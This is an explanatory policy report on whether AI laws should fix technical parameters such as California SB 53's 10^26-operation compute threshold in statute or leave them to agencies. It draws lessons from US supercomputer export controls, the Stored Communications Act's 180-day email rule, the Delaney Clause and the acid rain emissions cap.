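# Fixing technical parameters in AI law or leaving them to agencies

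## Who sets the numbers in a technology law, and who can change them

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on technical details such as how large a model must be before the law covers it, which abilities count as dangerous, and which tests a developer must run. A legislature can write these details into the statute or leave a government agency to set and revise them. California's legislature put its most important one in the statute. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It covers companies that develop "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

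California's executive branch cannot change that number. The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, gives the state's Department of Technology only an advisory role. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the department must review whether the definition still fits models at the frontier of AI development and send its recommendations to the Legislature. Committee staff in the California Assembly described this as offering guidance. Changing the number therefore requires a new bill, passed by both houses and signed by the governor. Legislators seem to have expected to return to the subject. They wrote in the Act's opening findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

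The 10^26 threshold is a *technical parameter*, meaning a number, definition or test in a law that depends on the state of a technology. SB 53 also contains numbers that don't, such as those in its definition of a catastrophic incident as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. *Hard-coding* is writing a technical parameter into the statute, so that only the legislature can change it. *Delegation* is giving an agency or the executive the power, by statute, to set or revise one. The European Union combined the two. Its AI Act of 2024 contains a similar threshold of 10^25 operations, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, may amend.

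### What 10^26 operations means

The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, or a hundred trillion trillion. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so the European threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of the Californian threshold of 10^26.

An operation here is one piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Computers store numbers with a fractional part in a format called floating point, and a FLOP is one floating-point operation. (SB 53 also counts operations on whole numbers.) An AI model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers also call these parameters, which is unrelated to the legal sense of the word. Training repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, and a *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute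 above which a legal duty or presumption applies.

Training compute is a total number of operations, while chip makers usually advertise speed in operations per second. The two are easy to confuse because their abbreviations look alike. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used both, with one threshold for models and another for computing clusters. According to a California Senate analysis, the cluster threshold was a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that maximum would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. Real training runs take longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum.

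Drafters also have to decide which operations count. SB 53 counts those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train a model that began below it.

### Inputs, capabilities and tests

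Training compute is an input measure, as are the number of weights, the size of the training dataset and the cost of the training run. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, compares the options in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper written soon after the SB 1047 veto. Compute has practical advantages over the other measures because developers can estimate it before they start, outsiders can verify it, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. A company therefore knows in advance whether the law will apply, and a government can attach duties to the training itself. California's legislators included this advance knowledge in the criteria for the Department of Technology's yearly review, so the department must consider whether a developer could tell before training begins that the law will cover it.

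The drawback is that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk, and either correlation can weaken.

Capability definitions directly describe what a model can do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, for example, covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as by making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A definition like this still works if developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, but it is much harder to apply than a compute threshold. Researchers measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are standardised sets of tasks, and good benchmarks for general-purpose models are notoriously difficult to build. In general, a capability can also only be measured once the model exists, so a law that relied on capabilities alone could govern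 a model's release but could do little to regulate its development. In comments on a report to California's governor, the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, the lawyers Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggest using compute as a first filter and capability evaluations to correct it.

The remaining parameters concern testing, including who must test or audit, how often, and by what method. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. According to a California Assembly analysis, that duty was to start only in 2030, to give a young industry of AI auditors time to grow, so the date was a guess about the state of a technology. The enacted Act is looser. It requires large developers to publish how they use third parties and how they define and assess dangerous capabilities,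 but lets them choose the tests. Auditors can review a company's procedures at any time, even before there is a model to test.

### The levels of law, and how long each takes to change

The same parameter can sit in a statute, a regulation, an executive order, a guidance document or a standard written outside government.

Statutes are usually the slowest to change, though the range is wide. SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months, helped by a year of argument over SB 1047. EU laws passed in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term took an average of 17 months when Parliament and the Council of member-state governments agreed at first reading, and 39 months when they needed a second (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). The AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's draft of April 2021 (commentary published with *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl.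 and Council of June 13, 2024*). Amendments can go faster. The Commission proposed changes to the Act in 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made them law on 8 July 2026.

In the US, a *regulation*, or rule, is a binding legal text that an agency issues under power given by a statute. (In the EU, the word means a type of statute, such as the AI Act.) To issue or amend a regulation, a US agency normally goes through *notice and comment*. It publishes a draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, takes public comments, answers them and publishes the final text, which takes effect 30 to 60 days later. A White House office also reviews important rules. This review takes roughly two and a half months, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026).

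Estimates of how long the whole rulemaking process takes vary considerably. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, closely studied 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites the advocacy group Public Citizen's figure of about two and a half years for economically significant rules. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification*, a libertarian rebuttal of the complaint that rulemaking is too slow, gives the lowest figure, a median of 401 days for 361 major rules issued between 2005 and 2014, counted from the first public notice that the agency was working on the rule.

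Part of the gap arises because a few rules that take a decade raise an average but barely change a median. Cato also included 22 rules that agencies issued without a proposal, though excluding them raises the median only to 440 days. Cato's sample is far larger than GAO's and is probably the better guide to how long an ordinary rule takes.

A revised compute threshold might not be an ordinary rule, however, so the variation in Cato's data is more useful here. Agencies finished 61 major rules under the financial and health insurance laws of 2010 by the end of 2012, because the White House wanted them. The federal workplace safety agency, which expects a fight with industry over nearly everything it proposes, issued only four rules in the ten years, each taking a decade on average. A new threshold could plausibly be in force within about a year if the administration favours it, but could take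 many times longer if the administration does not care about it or large companies oppose it.

Agencies can also skip the public comment stage for "good cause" or where a statute allows it. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* review covers 128 rules issued this way between January 2013 and January 2025. Of these, 55 dealt with COVID-19, which leaves about six a year on all other subjects, so it would be unwise to design an AI law around this shortcut.

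The EU's nearest equivalent for the compute threshold is the *delegated act*, by which the Commission amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law. According to the European Commission's *Implementing acts* page, the Commission consults experts from the member states, takes public feedback on a draft for four weeks and adopts the act, after which Parliament and the Council generally have two months to object. Chapter XI of the EU AI Act sets the objection period at three months, extendable by three more, and expressly includes changes to the compute threshold. The procedure therefore takes four to seven months, not counting drafting, but the Commission may not start it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged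 one.

Executive orders and guidance can change faster still. An executive order is a US president's signed instruction to the federal government, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. President Biden's order set a 10^26 threshold for reporting duties, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, fifteen months after it was issued. Guidance is an agency's published account of how it reads a law. It does not bind the courts, and the agency can usually replace it without a comment period.

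A law can give legal effect to a standard written by an outside body, such as an international standards organisation, by naming it. Lawyers call this *incorporation by reference*. If the law names one edition (static incorporation), someone has to amend the law to adopt the next. If later editions count as well (dynamic incorporation), the outside body can change what the law requires without a legislative vote or rulemaking.

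### Expertise and speed against legitimacy and resilience

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the general trade-off between setting a definition in statute and leaving it to an agency. A bill can be blocked at more points than an agency rule can. Agencies can also issue more rules, in more detail, than Congress can, update them more easily, and develop expertise in narrow fields that congressional offices mostly cannot because they have so much else to cover. But statutes have more democratic legitimacy and hold up better in court. A company can ask a court to strike down an agency's definition on grounds that are unavailable against a statute, such as that the agency exceeded the power Congress gave it, and US courts have recently become more receptive to that argument.

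Resilience in this sense is protection from judges, but a parameter also needs protection from later governments. An agency's threshold might survive every lawsuit and disappear after the next election. *Reversal* is a later government's deliberate loosening or removal of a parameter. An agency follows much the same procedure to drop a rule as to improve it, so whatever makes updating quick also makes abandonment quick. Changes of government already affect when agencies issue rules. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* overview notes that in the last 120 days of the Clinton, Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations, agencies published about 2.5 times as many regulations as at other times. A legislature can repeal a statute too, but a new president or governor cannot do so alone.

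The opposite danger is an *outdated parameter*, one that now covers much more or much less than lawmakers intended because the technology has changed. Arnold and Bernardo think lawmakers should expect this by default. A compute threshold covers too little once developers can build dangerous models below it, whether by training more efficiently, by distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one) or by using more computation when the model runs. It covers too much once models above it are commonplace and officials understand their risks well, and the same threshold can have both problems at once.

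Writing a technical parameter into the statute makes it difficult to change. This guards against a government that sets out to reverse it, but also makes the parameter harder to update when it becomes outdated, which can happen without anyone doing anything.

Legislators can put a broad definition in a statute and direct an agency to write a more detailed one and keep it updated. Biden's order had this structure, although it was not a statute. It described dangerous models in general terms and instructed the Department of Commerce to set the exact technical conditions and revise them regularly. The 10^26 figure applied until the department did so. A statute would also keep the broad definition in force if a later government withdrew the agency's number, though courts might then have to work out what the definition covers.

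The usual objection to letting an agency update a parameter is that it will extend the law to systems the legislature never had in mind. To prevent this, Arnold and Bernardo propose a purpose clause in the statute that confines updates to, for example, the most advanced models of the day, along with reviews at fixed intervals and a list of evidence the agency must consider. These limits make delegation easier for a legislature to accept, but if they are too tight, the parameter can still become outdated. An agency that may only raise or lower a number of operations can do nothing if operations stop being the right thing to count. US officials had a similar problem with export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s and early 2000s, when they revised the number repeatedly until the unit itself was obsolete.

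## US export limits on supercomputers, 1991 to 2006

From the early 1990s until 2006, US companies needed a licence to export computers above a certain speed to many countries. Fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft, and the government wanted to keep the best ones from countries such as Russia and China without obstructing ordinary trade. Congress had authorised the Commerce Department to require licences, and the executive branch set the speed threshold.

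These controls are the closest precedent for a compute threshold. In both cases, officials count arithmetic operations because they cannot easily measure the danger itself, and the number that makes a machine or model exceptional keeps rising. But the export limits applied to a computer's speed, while an AI threshold applies to the total number of operations used in training.

### One scale for every computer

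Officials measured computers by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated a machine's score from its design, without having to time it on a real task. The formula combined several kinds of arithmetic, and the output of all the machine's processors, into one figure. A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS could, in theory, perform two billion operations a second.

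An earlier measure, the processing data rate, had become hard to apply by the late 1980s because engineers were building computers in so many different ways. In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush asked for international talks on supercomputer controls to begin by January 1991, and export officials used the occasion to look for a new measure. MTOPS gave exporters and officials a common scale for machines of any design. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) describe supporters still defending MTOPS on those grounds long after its faults were known, because they thought an imperfect benchmark was better than none.

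At first the government treated any computer of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer. In September 1993 the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the threshold to 2,000. According to Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, a news report from the time, industry lobbyists had sought that exact level during six weeks of meetings. Japan, the other major manufacturer, which had an agreement with the US on supercomputer sales, protested. The Bureau of Export Administration (1994), the Commerce agency then in charge of export licences, set the threshold at 1,500 the following February.

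In January 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). Companies could sell any computer to Tier 1, which was mainly Western Europe and Japan, and almost none to Tier 4, which included Iran and Libya. Tier 2 had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Arguments over the next ten years were mostly about Tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Companies needed a licence to sell these countries computers above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers.

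### Congress writes 2,000 MTOPS into law

Congress soon decided that the administration had loosened the controls too far. It was reacting to reports that Russia and China had evaded the controls and acquired US supercomputers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). Russia's nuclear weapons centre at Arzamas-16, for example, had reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines. Congress put new rules in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997 after twice threatening a veto.

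A company had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, according to the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. Commerce then had 24 hours to tell the departments of Defense, Energy and State and the government's arms control agency. The company needed a licence only if one of them, or Commerce itself, objected in writing within ten days.

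Congress wrote the 2,000 figure into the law only as a starting point. The president could set a new notice level by sending Congress a report on whether other countries could supply such machines, every militarily significant use of them, and the effect of those uses on US security. The new level could not take effect for six months. Congress did not have to approve it, so the delay mainly gave members time to pass a law blocking an increase they opposed.

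Congress made other parts of the act harder to change. The president had to wait 120 days to take a country off the list, and could not remove nuclear-weapon states outside NATO, such as Russia and China. Commerce also had to inspect every machine above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery, and originally only Congress could change that threshold. *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, published by the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of weapons, quotes a Commerce official, William Reinsch, warning that the checks would continue "in perpetuity". The group was less worried about the workload, citing Reinsch's own testimony that companies were exporting only about two affected computers a week.

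That estimate was soon out of date. Companies exported 390 such machines in fiscal 1998, and the Commerce Department had inspected 104 of them when GAO checked for its report *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. President Clinton then began raising the levels.

| Announced | Licence needed above, for civilian buyers in Tier 3 (MTOPS) | Notice needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
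| January 1996 | 7,000 | no notice rule |
| November 1997 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000, from February 2001 |

Twice in 2000, the president announced a higher notice level within weeks of the previous one taking effect. He had little choice, because ordinary computers were catching up with the limits. In August 2000 the fastest chip in mass-market computers ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and a 6,100 MTOPS chip was due that autumn. If the statutory figure had stayed at 2,000 MTOPS, a company selling one good desktop computer to a customer in India would have had to notify the government in advance, and Commerce would have had to inspect the machine after delivery.

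In October 1999 Congress tied the inspection level to the notice level, so that both would rise together, and in October 2000 it cut the six-month wait to 60 days. The shorter wait applied only to later proposals, so the August 2000 level did not take effect until February 2001. In January 2002 a Commerce official told Congress that about 700 inspections were still outstanding, including some on computers no longer advanced enough to be controlled.

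Clinton raised the Tier 3 licence level again, to 85,000 MTOPS, in January 2001. He said he favoured ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard to base them on, but kept them because the 1998 act required it. He advised the incoming Bush administration to seek repeal. In May 2003 the House of Representatives defeated a repeal amendment by 217 to 207. The statute therefore kept a president from abolishing the controls, but it did much less to keep them strict. President Bush had raised the Tier 3 licence level to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, 95 times the number Congress had written into law a little over four years earlier.

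### Levels that followed the market

Officials based these limits on which computers they considered impossible to control. In August 2000, they set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because the computer industry expected machines with eight processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available by early 2001. They used the same reasoning for the 2002 limit. A single Itanium, a new Intel chip, scored about 6,500 MTOPS, and McLoughlin and Fergusson put a server with 32 of them at 190,000.

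GAO repeatedly found the reasoning behind the increases inadequate. Its *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford University study used to justify the 1996 increase lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and did not assess how countries of concern might use them. Its *Export Controls* (1999) concluded that the president's report on the July 1999 increase implied more foreign supply than the evidence showed, since US companies and their partners dominated the market. GAO later said it could not assess the justification because the administration had never defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

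GAO compared the president's August 2000 report with a 1998 study sponsored by the departments of Defense and Commerce. The study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The law required the president's report to address all of them, but it covered 22. Defense officials said that they lacked the resources for a new review and had chosen three of the study's ten categories. The report also did not explain how any particular use would affect US security.

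GAO called the decision behind the 2002 increase "analytically weak" and apparently premature. It surveyed ten companies and found only one with a 32-processor Itanium system, according to *GAO*, an IT World Canada news story about the review. Such flaws didn't stop an increase from taking effect, because the act made the president wait after submitting a report but set no penalty for a bad one.

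Following the market had a reasonable defence. If a Chinese laboratory can buy an equivalent machine elsewhere, or build one, a US licence requirement loses an American company a sale and protects nobody. Companies also argued that export earnings paid for the research that kept the US ahead. But the sales at stake were modest. US exports of computers and components to China were $780 million in 2004, about 3 percent of all US exports in that category.

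A computer remains just as useful to a weapons designer after it becomes common. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter, on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, part of a congressional investigation into China's acquisition of US technology, judged that machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more could be used to design nuclear warheads but were not necessary. A limit based on military usefulness would have stayed fairly constant, while one based on what the government could realistically control had to keep rising. Lawmakers face the same choice with an AI compute threshold, which they can aim at a fixed level of danger or at the most advanced models of the time.

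In 2006 the Defense Department told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that listing every military application was impractical because there were too many and computers changed too fast. GAO replied that the president's report did not mention this and that the agencies had not asked Congress to change the reporting requirement.

### Clusters and the failure of the unit

Engineers were also learning to link many cheap computers into a cluster that worked on one problem. By May 1999, two months before the first increase in the limit under the 1998 act, a Commerce advisory committee had reported that clusters built from readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The August 2000 licence limit was 28,000 MTOPS and applied to individual machines. GAO found a cluster already running at a research centre in India and concluded that the export control system could not keep such computing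 power from countries of concern.

This weakens GAO's other complaint somewhat. If buyers could already assemble 70,000 MTOPS from uncontrolled parts, raising the limit on single machines to 28,000 gave them less new capability than it appeared to, though still some. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to operate, because without a vendor's software the staff had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand.

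MTOPS was also a poor guide to the power of a single machine. The Stanford study behind the 1996 increase had concluded that it was a poor benchmark for export control. In December 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that the real performance of computers varied by a factor of two from their calculated scores, and expected the gap to grow. In December 2000 GAO recommended that Commerce convene experts to look for alternatives, which the department did in 2004. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a replacement in December 2005. The US adopted it in April 2006, more than ten years after the government's own study had criticised MTOPS. Officials had raised the limit many times in between.

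The Bureau of Industry and Security, which succeeded the Bureau of Export Administration and now also runs the controls on AI chips, described two flaws in MTOPS in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). MTOPS counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors had become very good at because they used it for sound and video, so it overstated their ability to do scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It also failed to separate ordinary machines from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and perform much better on some important military problems.

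Suppose that a large commercial server and a vector supercomputer both scored 150,000 MTOPS. Any MTOPS limit would control both or neither, even though the supercomputer might be far more valuable to a weapons laboratory.

The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, the precision that scientific work typically needs. It multiplies each processor's maximum rate by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind, then adds up the results. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), or a trillion weighted operations per second. The new limit for Tier 3 was 0.75 WT, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a non-vector machine at 2.5 trillion. The bureau acknowledged that the 0.3 weight was a rough approximation.

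The new unit was a more sensible basis for the remaining controls, but it did not solve the older problems. Officials did not find a way to control clusters, and instead set the limit high enough to allow for those China already had. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the agencies had not documented how they arrived at 0.75. Of 29 computers that Commerce had licensed under strict conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a licence. The limit also had to rise again. The Wassenaar countries agreed to a higher one in December 2009, and the president reported to Congress in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, a trade newsletter.

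An agency can fail to update a number even when it has full power to do so. Until 2006, a Commerce Department rule on licence processing still contained a figure of 500 MTOPS because officials had repeatedly overlooked it when raising the main control level.

Changing the unit, rather than just the number, also raised a legal question. The 1998 act allowed the president to establish a new "composite theoretical performance level", and Adjusted Peak Performance was a different measure. McLoughlin and Fergusson thought the switch might need congressional approval. The White House (2006) simply notified Congress that the new level under the act would be 0.75 WT, and GAO criticised the justification but did not question the president's power to make the switch. Under a stricter reading of the act, the president could have kept raising the MTOPS figure for notices but would have needed a new law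 to stop using MTOPS.

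## Email storage, food additives and acid rain: three statutory rules that went out of date

The 1998 export act let the president raise the limit Congress had written into it, but three earlier US statutes set technical parameters that only Congress could change. These were a 1958 ban on food additives that cause cancer, a 1986 rule about the age of stored email, and a 1990 cap on sulphur dioxide pollution. All three became outdated, and Congress has amended only the food rule, 38 years after passing it.

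### The 180-day rule for stored email

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how police and prosecutors obtain messages from the companies that store them. If the provider has held a message for 180 days or less, they need a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. For older messages, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* also allows two easier options. Officials can use a subpoena, a written demand they can issue without a judge's approval, or a court order, which requires only specific facts giving reasonable grounds to think the message is relevant to a criminal investigation. In either case they must notify the customer, though they can sometimes delay the notice.

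This distinction suited the way email worked in 1986. Storage was expensive, and people generally dialled in, downloaded their messages and kept them on their own computers. Congress therefore treated a message still on the provider's machine after six months as abandoned.

Storage later became so cheap that companies gave it away, and people began leaving years of mail on their providers' servers. A message's age no longer showed whether its owner still cared about it. Police needed a warrant to search someone's desk for a year-old letter, but only a subpoena to get a year-old email from the same person's account.

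Federal investigators used the easier routes against Steven Warshak, an Ohio businessman accused of fraud. They made his internet provider hand over 27,000 emails without a warrant and without telling him, according to *Federal Appeals Court Finds A "Reasonable Expectation of Privacy" in Email* (2010), a summary by the privacy campaign group EPIC. In December 2010, in United States v. Warshak, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three nearby states held that this violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. It declared the Act unconstitutional insofar as it let the government obtain such emails without a warrant.

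The court still let the prosecution's use of Warshak's emails stand because the investigators had relied in good faith on the statute. His conviction largely survived, as *Sixth Circuit Holds Probable Cause Warrant Required for Private Email*, a law firm's account, explains. The court had reached a similar conclusion about email in a 2007 Warshak case, but its full bench vacated that ruling a year later.

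The 1986 Act's categories also caused problems. The Act sorts companies by the service they provide, such as carrying messages or storing and processing data for customers, and a modern email company does both. In an archived manual, the U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to classify the provider and then the information before working out which procedure applies. Connolly (2018), in a law journal note, counted at least six statutes or rules and nine types of legal process governing police access to communications, and called the framework "in disarray".

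Between 1988 and 2018, Congress passed fourteen acts that amended this section of the Code, and none of them changed the 180-day threshold. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 even extended the rule to stored voice messages.

The most promising repair was the Email Privacy Act, which would have required a warrant for email of any age. The House of Representatives passed it by 419 votes to 0 in April 2016, but it stalled in a Senate committee, where some senators wanted to add new surveillance powers for the FBI. Civil regulators also objected. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, can issue subpoenas but cannot obtain warrants, so it stood to lose a way of getting email from providers. The House passed the bill again in 2017. An amendment drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) contained the same warrant requirement but did not become law either. The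 180-day rule was still in the U.S. Code in mid-2026.

Warshak probably made Congress less likely to act, because it removed most of the practical harm. The Justice Department told Congress in 2013 that it saw no principled basis for treating older email differently, and large providers insist on a warrant. But the ruling binds federal courts in only four states. Elsewhere, the protection of older email depends on the Justice Department's policy, the providers' insistence on a warrant and the likelihood that other courts would agree with the Sixth Circuit. A later administration could change that policy without Congress's approval.

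The Act still deserves some credit for requiring a warrant for recent messages in 1986, when it was unclear whether the Constitution protected email at all. That requirement has lasted for forty years, even as Congress expanded surveillance powers after the September 2001 attacks.

### The Delaney Clause

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 required companies to show that an additive was safe before they put it in food. Representative James Delaney of New York, who had led a House investigation into chemicals in food, secured a clause that barred regulators from treating an additive as safe if it was "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", or if appropriate safety tests showed that it caused cancer.

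The clause contains no number, but it is still a technical parameter because the result of applying it depends on what laboratories can detect. A complete ban was a sensible precaution at the time, because scientists knew of relatively few substances that caused cancer and had no accepted way to calculate a safe dose of any of them.

Toxicologists then fed large doses of many more chemicals to animals and found many more that caused tumours. Chemists also got better at finding traces in food. They could typically detect a residue at around one part per million in the late 1950s, and often at one part per billion or sometimes less by the 1980s. Food that would have passed as free of a chemical in 1958 could now fail, even if it contained the same amount. Scientists had also developed ways to estimate the cancer risk from very small doses, which weakened the original reason for allowing none.

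The Delaney Clause caused the most trouble with pesticides. A different part of the law, which let regulators accept some risk, covered residues on raw crops. But processing can concentrate a residue, as when grapes dry into raisins. If the level in the processed food rose above the level allowed on the raw crop, the law treated the residue as a food additive and the clause applied, so a pesticide could be legal on grapes but illegal in raisins.

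This happened to the pesticides benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin. According to LexPlug's *Les v. Reilly*, a summary for law students, their residues became concentrated in foods such as raisins and oils. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, had approved them as food additives when there was no evidence that they caused cancer. In 1988 it found that they did, but it kept the approvals because it considered the risk negligible.

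A federal appeals court in California rejected this reasoning in Les v. Reilly in July 1992, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992). It held that the clause banned any additive that caused cancer, and that the EPA could not make an exception for tiny risks. Under this reading, the EPA's risk estimates were irrelevant even if they were correct.

The clause could also produce perverse results. It covered only cancer, so a pesticide with a tiny cancer risk faced an absolute ban, while one that damaged nerves faced a more flexible safety test. Farmers who could no longer use the first might switch to the second.

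Les v. Reilly put dozens of other pesticides at risk, so farmers and food companies had a strong reason to want a new law. Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act in 1996, without a dissenting vote in the House. The act took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause. For these residues, it replaced the clause's fixed test with one standard for raw and processed food, a reasonable certainty that the residue will do no harm. The EPA decides what this means for each pesticide, and Congress gave it ten years to review the limits already in force. The Delaney Clause still applies to other food additives.

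The House also passed the email bill unanimously, but it did not become law. One likely reason for the different outcome is that Warshak eased the pressure for reform by reducing the harm from an outdated rule, while Les v. Reilly increased that pressure by enforcing an outdated rule in full against businesses with influence in Congress.

Whether the Delaney Clause failed is partly a matter of opinion. The EPA tried to loosen the ban without going to Congress, and the statute prevented it, which is the main purpose of hard-coding a rule. Someone who distrusted the agency's risk estimates, or the administration overseeing it, could see Les v. Reilly as a success. The case against the clause depends on the estimates being good enough to rely on, and by 1996 Congress evidently thought they were.

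### The acid rain cap

Power stations that burn coal containing sulphur release sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the atmosphere and falls as acid rain. By the late 1980s many people in the US feared for the country's lakes and forests. Congress responded with the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which passed the Senate by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21.

The law limited total emissions instead of requiring each plant to install particular equipment. From 1995 it covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units, and from 2000 it covered about 3,200 units, nearly all the fossil-fuel generating capacity in the mainland US. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, a review by the economists Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), gives the annual cap from 2000 as 8.95 million tons, about half the 1980 level. The U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and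 new units* gives 8.90 million, with several listed exceptions that account for the difference.

The EPA gave power companies permits called allowances, each covering one ton of sulphur dioxide emissions. A company that cut its emissions could sell its spare allowances or save them for later years, and one that emitted more than its allowances covered had to buy more, so companies made the cuts wherever they were cheapest. A company without enough allowances faced a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton, and continuous monitors on the plants made cheating difficult.

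Congress set the cap at a point just before further cuts were expected to become much more expensive. The reduction also had to be large enough to satisfy environmental groups and fulfil a campaign pledge by President George H. W. Bush. Congress did not choose the cap by comparing costs and benefits, because nobody had credible estimates of the benefits at different levels.

The programme worked well for a decade. Power station emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although coal-fired generation rose by 25 percent. Emissions reached the long-term target in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million tons by 2010. Almost every company complied, and there was less litigation than usual for an environmental programme. Schmalensee and Stavins estimate that the programme cost 15 to 90 percent less than various rules that would have told plants how to cut pollution.

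Some of this was luck, because railway deregulation in 1976 and 1980 had made it much cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to eastern power stations. Deregulation accounted for about a third of the emission cuts in the early years.

The cap's stability also helped. Companies could save allowances for later, which gave them a reason to cut emissions early only if they expected the allowances to keep their value. The Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama administrations all ran the programme, and none of them could raise the cap on its own. Schmalensee and Stavins list later uncertainty about whether the government would lower the cap as one possible reason for higher costs, though economists dispute how much it mattered.

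#### New evidence about health

In 1990 some studies predicted that the programme's benefits would roughly equal its costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95 percent of the benefits had nothing to do with acid rain. Sulphur dioxide also forms inhalable particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, and in the decade after 1990 researchers found growing evidence that these particles harm people's health. The benefits to lakes and forests were fairly small, partly because ecosystems recovered much more slowly than scientists had expected.

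With benefits more than fifty times the costs, there was a strong case for a lower cap, although estimates of total benefits cannot establish exactly how much lower. The price of an allowance also gave the EPA a running measure of what the next ton would cost to remove. The 1990 law let the agency run the market but gave it no power to change the cap in response to this evidence.

Congress did provide for later action in another part of the same act, which set a separate limit of 5.60 million tons a year for industrial sources. The U.S. Code requires the EPA to respond if it expects emissions to exceed that limit, but the provision gives the agency no way to lower it.

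President George W. Bush asked Congress in 2002 to tighten the power station cap, but his Clear Skies bill died in committee in March 2005. Two months later the EPA tried to get much the same result with a regulation, the Clean Air Interstate Rule. McCarthy, Parker and Meltz (2008) wrote in *Clean Air After the CAIR Decision* that the rule was widely regarded as the administration's most significant environmental measure.

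The EPA based the rule on a different part of the Clean Air Act, which requires it to ensure that each state stops pollution that contributes significantly to another state's failure to meet air quality standards. The rule covered 28 states and the District of Columbia. It used the existing allowances, but from 2010 a power company in the new trading scheme would have had to give up two for each ton it emitted, and nearly three from 2015. The rule would have effectively lowered the cap in those states without amending it.

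#### The 2008 ruling

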